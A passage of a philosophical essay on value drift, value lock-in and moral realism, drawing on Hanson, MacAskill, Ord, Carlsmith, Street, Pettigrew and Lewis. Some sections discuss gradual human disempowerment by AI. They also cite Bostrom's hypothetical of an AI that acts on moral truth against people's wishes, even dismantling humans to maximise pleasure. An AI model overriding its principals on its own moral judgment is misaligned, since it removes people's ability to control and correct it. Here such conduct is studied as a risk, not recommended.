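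The first study also relied on memory. To check it, Quoidbach and colleagues used a survey in which 3,808 Americans took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, the two tests agreed at 0.52, compared with 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change. The memories therefore looked accurate, while people seemed to have predicted too little change. But people who take a test twice give slightly different answers even if they haven't changed, which exaggerates the real change. Rating present and future selves in one sitting largely avoids this problem, so the predictions may have been better than they looked.

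Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, tracked personal change, including change in values, in 155 students over a year and in 203 others over the four months around graduation. On average, both groups changed more than they had predicted, and they were especially bad at foreseeing changes for the worse. In the first group, students whose personality scores fell over the year dropped by about 12 points out of 100 on average, though they had expected to gain nearly 4. Those whose scores rose gained 13, having expected about 8. The students' values showed the same asymmetry.

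If this holds more widely, people mostly miss the changes they would now least like, the ones a guard would be meant to stop. But the participants were young and the periods short, and random variation in their answers could again explain part of the result. When Molouki and colleagues tested two personality questionnaires for consistency over two weeks, the longer one was more consistent. It was also the only measure in their studies that didn't show the general pattern of underestimated change.

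A later dispute about life satisfaction shows how much the findings depend on the measure. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, followed 2,390 Americans and found that only 36% had expected too little change over the next decade, while 38% were accurate and 26% had expected too much. Using the same survey, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, found that people underestimated the amount of change on average. They argued that a group's average satisfaction can stay nearly constant while each person's keeps changing. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, replied that the direction of change also matters. They found an average actual change of 0.97 points on an eleven-point scale, compared with a predicted 0.82, so people did underestimate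 the change, but only slightly.

The illusion also varies between countries. The Psychologist reports that Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura found differences between Japanese and American adults. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime. Respondents rated personality as changing less than nearly everything else, including health and income, but data on about 167,000 people in four countries showed that personality changed about as much as those things, and often more.

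These studies give some support to the idea that people treat their present selves as more final than they are, though none of them asked anyone to predict what society would value in a century. A generation that made this mistake would see little risk in making its values permanent, just as the music fans saw little risk in paying $129.

### Strange descendants and failing cultures

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that new habits come less from moral progress than from adapting to new circumstances. He thinks our descendants will probably differ from us as much as we differ from our ancestors, and that much of what they do will seem wrong, or just weird, to us.

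In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he adds that cultures have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and he expects those two to speed up more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's pace, cultures would change as much in twenty years as they now would in a thousand. Farmers in 1300 never had to meet us, but a woman of thirty might, by the age of fifty, have to live among successors who are strange to her and more powerful than she is.

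Hanson also suspects that most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood them, and he partly credits ignorance for progress. If he is right, our ancestors didn't endorse the path that led to us, even step by step, because endorsing a change requires understanding it.

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Robin Hanson says that fighting our descendants because they are strange would be a "huge evolutionary mistake". He counts future AI systems as descendants because people are training them to value friendship, art, law and liberty, and he expects them to pass those values on. But natural selection also favours traits we have reason to resist, such as violent jealousy. And if future humans will be as alien to us as machines, we could conclude that we should worry about both.

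Hanson has since come to worry about some cultural change himself. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that culture used to correct itself through competition. Three hundred years ago, there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and if one adopted customs that left it hungry or defenceless, its neighbours soon replaced it. Today a single elite culture sets norms for much of the world, and wars and famines rarely destroy a culture. People also admire activists who change norms, while circumstances change faster than ever. Shared norms can therefore become *maladaptive*, meaning that they make a culture less likely to last. (Some of this isn't value drift as defined above, because the activists choose the changes.)

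Hanson's main example of cultural drift is low fertility. He projects that the world's population will shrink and innovation will stop, until religious groups such as the Amish, who double in number every twenty years, come to dominate. At that rate, 400,000 people would become about 410 million in 200 years. A reader in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* doubts this forecast because the Amish may change and rediscover liberal values as they grow.

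Hanson's two positions are consistent, because he objects to descendants who die out, not to strange ones. He tells people who don't care whether their culture is adaptive that maladaptive cultures will disappear, along with everything else they value. That gives them a reason to care about survival, but it doesn't make survival the test of which values are good, since a culture of contented killers might last for a very long time. Securing survival can also do too much harm. Hanson says that reviving poverty, war and disease might restore the old competition, though he admits that the harm would be severe.

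### Stopping too soon

The philosopher William MacAskill worries more that values will stop changing. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he warns of *value lock-in*, in which one set of values dominates for an extremely long time. Rulers have tried to lock in their values before, but they died and their successors held different ones. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove that obstacle, because software doesn't age and can copy itself exactly. A government that had such a system in 1300 might still be enforcing its laws against heresy.

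MacAskill would like a world that keeps exploring moral ideas, but he recognizes that preventing lock-in may, paradoxically, require locking in some things, such as free speech or the right to leave one society for another.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe and then begin a *long reflection* on what kind of future would be best. Humanity need not finish this reflection before doing anything else, but it should be confident about the general direction before taking any irreversible step. Unlike in Yudkowsky's proposal, real people would do the thinking, so they could follow the arguments and object to them.

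The people reflecting would also change over time. A reflection that lasted 300 years would pass through about ten generations, and the last might have the values of a society that had done little except reflect. Somebody would also have to stop impatient groups from acting early, and anyone powerful enough to do that for centuries could cause the lock-in that the reflection was meant to prevent.

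### Whose values would the guard protect?

Both a guard and a long reflection would work better if people's values were similar. In a later essay, Carlsmith questions whether they are by examining one of Yudkowsky's arguments about AI. Armstrong's Marxist and libertarian get on as neighbours but would do very different things with complete power over the universe. Similarly, an AI whose values differed only slightly from ours might build a future that was worthless to us.

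Carlsmith points out that this argument applies to humans as well as machines. With unlimited power, a classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian, who wants only to prevent suffering, might empty it of life. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a future of blissful simulated experiences that Yudkowsky considers worthless. People might converge after reflection, but Carlsmith says that nobody has yet given a good reason to expect this.

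Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that no one should trust anyone else with the future, or even herself next year, since reading a book or falling in love might slightly change her values. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks many people would do far better with the future than a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips. He also observes that people have always lived together without sharing exactly the same values. They have done so partly through a balance of power, which means they don't have to depend on how their neighbours would act as dictators.

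The same idea applies between generations. No past generation controlled the whole future, so each had to leave room for the next. One of Carlsmith's readers argues that every birth adds someone with different values and slightly reduces everyone else's share of power, yet few of us would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. But a balance of power protects only those who have some power. Carlsmith stresses that a world of many competing agents could still go badly if none of the powerful ones cared about the weak.

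### When culture no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains how people could lose that power without anyone seizing it. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a song or a belief spreads only if people repeat it. If AI systems gradually took over most work, writing and conversation, these institutions could carry on without human help and would face less pressure to serve human interests.

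In Hanson's peasant cultures, a custom that starved the villagers died out with them. That check might be lost, because a custom that spread mainly among machines could keep spreading however much it harmed people. Judging each step by the values of the people who take it would then achieve little. In the privacy example, each generation at least had to put up with the cameras before the next could grow up under them. Under gradual disempowerment, a change might happen even if people rejected it.

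People could respond to this forecast, perhaps by keeping control of courts and property or by using AI systems to argue for what they want. But they would have to act while institutions still depended on them.

### Four ways to protect the future

A generation that wants to influence its successors can use a constitution, preserve options, delay a change or make a permanent commitment, and each of these protects something different.

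| Tool | Does it protect present values? | Does it protect the ability to reconsider? |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution that bans or requires something | yes, until a large majority disagrees | yes, but makes change harder |
| Constitution that protects elections and free speech | only those two | yes, as long as people use them |
| Preserved options | keeps them available, but nobody has to adopt them | yes |
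| Delay | only while it lasts | yes, until it ends |
| Permanent commitment | yes, including the mistaken ones | no, on that subject |

Americans wrote a ban on alcohol into their constitution in 1919 and removed it in 1933. The ban failed to protect the values behind it, but the amendment process let people correct what they had come to see as a mistake. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish human dignity or democracy as basic principles. Though permanent, this commitment mostly protects later citizens' power to change everything else, which is close to MacAskill's answer to his own paradox.

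Delay is most useful when people expect to learn something in the meantime. If the farmers of 1300 had postponed every new custom for a century, they would have gained little, because few could have learned how other people lived in that time. Delay also gives people's values more time to drift before anyone decides.

Keeping options open for later generations requires the least agreement with them. Medieval monks copied *On the Nature of Things*, in which the Roman poet Lucretius argues that the soul dies with the body and that the gods take no interest in us. The monks would have considered both claims false and dangerous, and parchment was expensive. They could have scraped the pages and reused them for psalms. Because some of them didn't, readers centuries later could judge Lucretius for themselves.

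## The abolition of slavery: does moral realism settle who judges?

The monks who copied Lucretius believed that the soul outlives the body, and many of the book's later readers did not. Nobody thinks that whether the soul survives depends on which group came first, or on how contented either was with its belief. Most people think of slavery in the same way. It was legal across much of the world in 1700, and in 1888 Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish it. Most would say that people eventually realized slavery had been wrong all along, not that their tastes changed, as they did when powdered wigs went out of fashion.

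If moral realists are right that slavery is wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants, slaveholders' approval never made it acceptable, and our disapproval isn't what makes it wrong. The initial, stepwise and final standpoints then all lose their authority. A change of values is good if it brings people closer to the moral truth and bad if it takes them further away, however much the people at the start or the end like or detest it. On this view, Gandhi's pills lead away from the truth and the contented killer's pills lead towards it, even though both series produced the same pattern of approvals.

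The philosopher Sharon Street rejects realism, which she defines in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) as the view that some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. A realist can accept that Hitler would not have been depraved if he had valued peace and human rights, but holds that, given what he did value, he was depraved whatever he or anyone else might conclude. For a realist, then, an idealized self's approval is at most a sign of what is good.

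*The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2012) sets out an ambitious version of realism. *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (Hauskeller, 2015) explains that they start from Henry Sidgwick's failure to show that it is more rational to pursue everyone's good than one's own. De Lazari-Radek and Singer trust a moral intuition most if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, if other careful thinkers independently share it, and if natural selection or some other process indifferent to truth doesn't explain it. They think selfishness and favouritism towards relatives fail the last test, because both help people leave descendants, while universal benevolence, which counts a stranger's good as much as one's own, passes it. On this view, an enslaved person's suffering matters as much as her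 owner's would, in any century.

### Approval as evidence

If realism is true, approval can't make a change good, but it may still be evidence that the change was good. Suppose a society has adopted new values and we start at even odds that they are right. We ask a woman who lives by them what she thinks. If she is a good judge, she approves with probability 0.9 if they are right and 0.1 if they are wrong. By Bayes' theorem, her approval raises the probability that they are right to

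(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

But suppose the change would have made her approve with probability 0.9 whether the values were right or wrong. Her endorsement is then bootstrapped, and the probability that the values are right stays at 0.5.

Often we don't know which process produced her approval. If both are equally likely, she approves with probability 0.9 if the values are right and 0.5 if they are wrong. Her approval then raises the probability that they are right to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64. This is less than 0.7, the midpoint between 0.9 and 0.5, because her approval also makes it more likely that the change simply produced it.

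| How she came to her view | Probability the values are right if she approves | If she disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| Good judgment | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| A change that produces approval either way | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Either process, equally likely | 0.64 | 0.17 |

In the last row, her disapproval would be more informative than her approval, because she would be objecting to something the change may have pushed her to like.

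Asking more people doesn't remove the doubt if they all went through the same change. If ten good judges approved independently, we could be almost certain they were right. But if there is an even chance that the change produced approval in all of them, agreement among ten judges, or even a million, can't raise the probability that they are right above about two-thirds.

The result also depends on the starting odds. A slaveholder who gives abolition a 1% chance of being right would move only to about 8% after hearing from one good judge. His 1% comes from his initial values, so they still influence what he concludes. We also need some way to check a judge's record before we call her good.

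### One true utility function

Pettigrew considers a theory that treats every change of values as a change of belief. Suppose there is one true utility function, which gives the correct score for every outcome, but nobody is sure what it is. The value a person gives an outcome s is then

U(s) = Σ P(OU is the true function) × OU(s),

where each OU is a function that might be the true one. His example is Effie, who is 20 and thinking of joining the army. She thinks it equally likely that a soldier's life is worth 9 or 1, and she is sure that a civilian's is worth 5. A soldier's life is therefore also worth 5 to her, and she is indifferent. By 30 she will be 90% confident of one answer or the other, so she will value a soldier's life at either 8.2 or 1.8. She has no idea which it will be, and the average of her two possible later valuations is 5, the same as her present one. She doesn't have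 to choose between her present and future values, because her present estimate already allows for what she may learn.

But she shouldn't always trust a later self. Pettigrew imagines a man who has just eaten magic mushrooms and knows that in ten minutes he will be very confident that he is floating in outer space. His future confidence gives him no reason to believe it now. Gandhi can dismiss the killer's moral opinions for the same reason, but only if he first shows that the murder pill, like the mushrooms, distorts his judgment instead of improving it.

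Pettigrew rejects the theory because it requires too many objective facts about value. He accepts some, such as that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratch on his finger. But he finds it extremely implausible that a single true function also determines whether a life among books is better than one spent in nature, or whether physics is better than playing in a band, and by exactly how much.

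His objection does not weaken the case against slavery, since a realist can believe that slavery is wrong without believing that physics has a correct score. But it limits how far realism can settle the other cases. There may be a truth about whether Gandhi should become a murderer but none about how frivolous Giang should be, or whether a woman who would be content either way should have a child. Where there is no such truth, we would still have to decide which of the person's selves to listen to.

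### Truths that vary with the judge

On some theories that sound realist, the answer still depends on whose standpoint we take. If value is relative to a species, as Agar thinks, posthumans and humans can both be right. Value may also be relative to one person, as on Railton's full-information view. In Street's example, that view makes a long life good for Ann, but it would stop being good for her if her attitudes changed enough. Whoever changed her attitudes would then have changed the facts about what is good for her, as well as her opinion of them. Street doesn't count Railton's view as realism.

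Someone might try to prevent this by tying the meaning of "good" to the attitudes people have today, so that a future slaveholding society could not make slavery good by coming to like it. Street replies that its members could tie the word to their own attitudes in the same way. When we said "slavery is bad" and they said "slavery is good", we would be using the words in different senses and so would not be disagreeing, and nothing would make our sense better than theirs. Using our sense to judge them would just be judging from the initial standpoint again.

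Even if moral realism is true, moral truths may depend partly on what people feel. Street imagines a patient whose drug makes him enjoy the sensation from his broken leg. The sensation itself no longer seems to give him a reason to stop it, though he has other reasons to let the leg heal. Street infers that pain is bad partly because the person who has it dislikes it. Realists can agree and say they always meant that pain is bad whatever anyone believes about it.

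But this reply doesn't settle which principle makes slavery wrong. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill imagine people designing digital minds that never complain and enjoy their servitude. If slavery is wrong only because it makes people suffer and frustrates their desires, perhaps nobody wrongs these servants by owning them. But their enjoyment makes no difference if owning anyone is wrong regardless of how they feel. Either principle could be true independently of our attitudes, and both condemn the slavery of 1800. A realist still has to find out which is correct to say whether changing the servants' minds would remove the wrong or only hide it.

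### Street's dilemma

Street doubts that anyone could find out. Her premise is that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Parents who wanted to harm their children left few descendants, so most of us think we have special duties to our children. If people had evolved more like lions, males might often feel they should kill other males' young, and mothers might not hold it against them. If our basic tendencies had been very different, reflecting on them would have led us to very different conclusions.

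A realist therefore has to say how these evolutionary pressures relate to moral truth. If they are unrelated, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine our course. We would arrive only by extraordinary luck. According to Street, careful thought doesn't solve the problem, because people can test a moral judgment only against their other moral judgments, which evolution has also influenced.

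The other option is that evolution helped people see moral truths. Street quotes Parfit's suggestion that nature selected humans for responding to reasons, as it selected cheetahs for speed. She calls this the *tracking account* and treats it as a scientific hypothesis, which has to compete with simpler ones. She argues instead that certain judgments led our ancestors to act in ways that helped them reproduce. For example, parents who thought they should feed their children did so, and left more descendants. Her explanation works whether or not the judgments are true. It is also clearer, because it isn't obvious how missing a moral truth would harm a creature in the way that missing a fire can. And it explains why people so readily treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, which the tracking account can hardly explain if that tendency is a mistake.

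Realists have several replies to Street's Darwinian dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the tracking account and argues that the three main objections to it fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, picks a normative claim and argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if the claim is true and the other if it is false, so the dilemma poses no new problem for them. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a Harvard class, describes a common reply that Street's argument proves too much, because evolution also influenced how people decide what to believe, yet few of us think that what the evidence supports depends on our attitudes.

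De Lazari-Radek and Singer instead accept much of Street's argument and use it to argue against partiality. Reason evolved because it helped people to survive, but people also used it to discover truths that didn't help them survive, such as those of higher mathematics. They think universal benevolence is another such discovery. This fits abolition well, since evolution would hardly have led anyone in London to give up sugar for the sake of strangers in Jamaica. But evolution also easily explains why we think suffering is bad. If that explanation undermines the belief, we may know that everyone's good counts equally without knowing what anyone's good is. If the belief survives the explanation, perhaps a parent's special concern for her child does too. Crisp (2025), in a paper that shares its title with theirs, *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argues for a more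 sceptical and collaborative way of doing philosophy, partly because equally capable people disagree.

### Would altered minds judge better?

Street says that any cause with enough influence on our values would raise her dilemma, not just evolution. If an implant or a competitive economy of uploads gave Colin his new values, we could ask whether that process had any connection with moral truth. An implant passes on whatever its designer believes, and an economy favours uploads that earn more. Being newer than evolution doesn't make either process sensitive to moral truth.

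Greater intelligence might help someone discover moral truths if those truths resemble mathematical ones. But Aristotle was one of the cleverest people of his age, and he argued that some people are slaves by nature. He mentions others who thought slavery unnatural, so he had heard the better view and rejected it. If Colin reasoned a thousand times faster but started from Aristotle's premises, he might just defend slavery more thoroughly.

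If an enhancement made it impossible for a slave owner to ignore what a whipping is like, it would remove a kind of ignorance that slavery relied on. It might also make it harder for him to be firm with a child who needs an operation. To decide whether it had improved his judgment overall, we would have to test him on questions whose answers we already know. We could ask whether slavery is wrong, and stop trusting him if he said no. That is a sensible precaution, but it relies on our own values. We would catch an enhancement that brought back an error we have escaped, but we might also reject a judge who had noticed an error we still make.

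### What agreement shows

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the spread of abolition weak evidence that people who think long enough reach the same moral conclusions. They point out that many countries gave up slavery and the slave trade under pressure from Britain. They also describe how the Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the American government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president received a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Later generations may sincerely hold a belief that their ancestors accepted only under pressure.

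Values could also have converged for reasons that won't last. Perhaps industrial economies do better when people are free and roughly equal. If so, the trend might stop once human labour is worth nothing. In its essay, Forethought observes that movements for equality often succeeded because the people who suffered could protest, strike and argue. Chickens, which people now kill at a rate of about 200 million a day, can't do any of these things, and a digital mind designed never to complain couldn't either.

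People may agree now only because they have thought so little. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk 10 metres must still be close together, but they may not be if they each walk 100 miles. Greater power could also drive people apart, as it would Armstrong's Marxist and libertarian.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, because there would be one moral truth for everyone to find. If it is false, even two classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. But if there is a moral truth, most people may find it strange or even repellent, and may decline to act on it.

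### Knowing and not caring

In a 1773 letter, the American politician Patrick Henry admitted that he could not justify owning slaves. He already accepted the moral truth that an abolitionist would have wanted him to discover, but he said he kept his slaves because of the "general inconvenience" of living without them.

Philosophers disagree about how to describe someone like Henry. Internalists say he must have been somewhat averse to owning slaves, while externalists think a person can believe an act is wrong and feel no aversion to it. Forethought's essay argues that the truth might fail to move people on either view. If externalism is right, they may learn it and carry on as before. If internalism is right, they may avoid learning anything that would make them want to give up what they have, as some people avoid conversations about charity. Someone who expects that a million years of reflection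 would stop him favouring his partner over strangers may still want to buy her a birthday present.

The economist Ted Chu asks people to care about something much further from their ordinary concerns. His *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (2014) holds that peace and happiness matter only as a means to a cosmic purpose, in which humanity's part is to create intelligent beings that will keep evolution going across the universe after we have gone. Blackford complains that Chu never makes clear whether this purpose comes from the universe or from our own choice. If the choice is ours, most people may choose something else. Blackford asks why we should adopt a purpose that comes from the universe when it serves nothing we value, and he doubts that the idea of such an obligation is coherent.

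A slaveholder could give an abolitionist the same reply. If abolition served none of the slaveholder's values, Blackford's argument would leave him with no reason to accept it. But other people would still have reasons to stop him, and the abolitionist could point to the enslaved people themselves, who could and did say what they valued. Chu can't point to anyone comparable, because the beings he wants us to create don't exist.

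In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers having designers tell an AI to do whatever is morally right and leave it to work out what that is. The AI could then act on moral truth without waiting for people to care about it, and the designers would not have to choose whose wishes to extrapolate or for how long. But they would need a different plan if there are no moral truths, and even if there are, people might hate the result. If morality requires as much pleasure as possible, for example, the AI might take us apart and use the material to build something that feels more pleasure. Bostrom therefore also considers telling the AI to follow humanity's extrapolated wishes only where they are morally permissible. This would rule out slavery while leaving Giang free to decide how serious to be, as long as morality permits more than one way to live.

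Either version depends on the AI finding the truth, and on people letting it act on what it finds. A planter who had built such an AI in 1750 might have thought it was broken when it freed the people he enslaved.

### Lewis's conditioners

In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis worried about what would happen if powerful people stopped believing in moral truth. He uses the Chinese word *Tao* for a set of principles he finds in many civilizations, such as honesty, mercy and duties to parents and children. Parents and teachers have always tried to influence the young, but they believed the Tao bound them as well as their pupils. Lewis compares them to grown birds teaching young ones to fly. He fears that later *conditioners* will have the science to give people any values the conditioners choose, and will treat them as a poultry-keeper treats chickens.

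Lewis thinks the conditioners would have nothing to guide them except whatever they happened to feel like doing. They could not ask which kind of person is good, because they would regard goodness as one more thing they could manufacture. Lewis doubts that any man in history has stepped outside traditional morality, gained power and used it kindly. Humanity's apparent power over nature would turn out to be the power of a few people over everyone born after them.

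Carlsmith accepts that such power would be dangerous but denies that giving up realism leads to this kind of tyranny. Someone can care about kindness and other people's freedom without believing in objective moral truths. If she decides not to engineer her grandchildren's loyalties out of respect for her grandchildren, Lewis should welcome her motive. Believing in moral truth isn't a reliable protection against tyranny either, since an inquisitor may believe in it completely.

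Slavery also makes Lewis's Tao look less secure as a standard. He takes many of his examples from Babylon, Greece, Rome and ancient Israel, which all practised slavery. He allows people to improve the Tao from within, and thinks "Do as you would be done by" is an advance on a rule that only forbids doing harm. An abolitionist could claim to be applying that principle to people her ancestors had left out. But slaveholders also quoted scripture, and both sides thought they were being faithful to the tradition.

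### Progress without moral truth

An anti-realist can still say that Patrick Henry was wrong. On one view Street describes, a judgment is mistaken if the person would give it up after testing all his judgments against each other. Henry kept slaves although he could find no justification for it, so by this standard he was wrong by his own values. If he had freed them, he would have corrected a mistake, not merely changed his tastes.

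The harder case is a slaveholder whose values are consistent. He knows what his slaves suffer, doesn't care, and would not care after any amount of reflection. The anti-realist can't accuse him of missing a fact. She can still call him cruel, take his slaves' side and help them escape, as most realists would. But when she calls abolition progress, she judges it by values he doesn't share, and he could call the return of slavery progress by his.

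She also has to say which values she is using, because the same two centuries can look better or worse depending on them. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that someone who wants as much happiness as possible might regret the fall in family size. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the country might now have more than a billion people, most of them probably glad to be alive. The same person would regret factory farms, which didn't exist in 1900 and now kill over 70 billion land animals a year.

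Abolition has an advantage over the case of Gandhi's pill that doesn't depend on moral realism. When a pill turns Gandhi into a killer, the only person who comes to approve is the man the pill changed, not his victims. Many of the people who approved most strongly of abolition were enslaved, and they had wanted to be free long before the law changed. In 1851, the American doctor Samuel Cartwright claimed that slaves who ran away had a disease, which he named drapetomania. He needed such a theory because they kept running away, even though their owners had spent generations trying to make them content.
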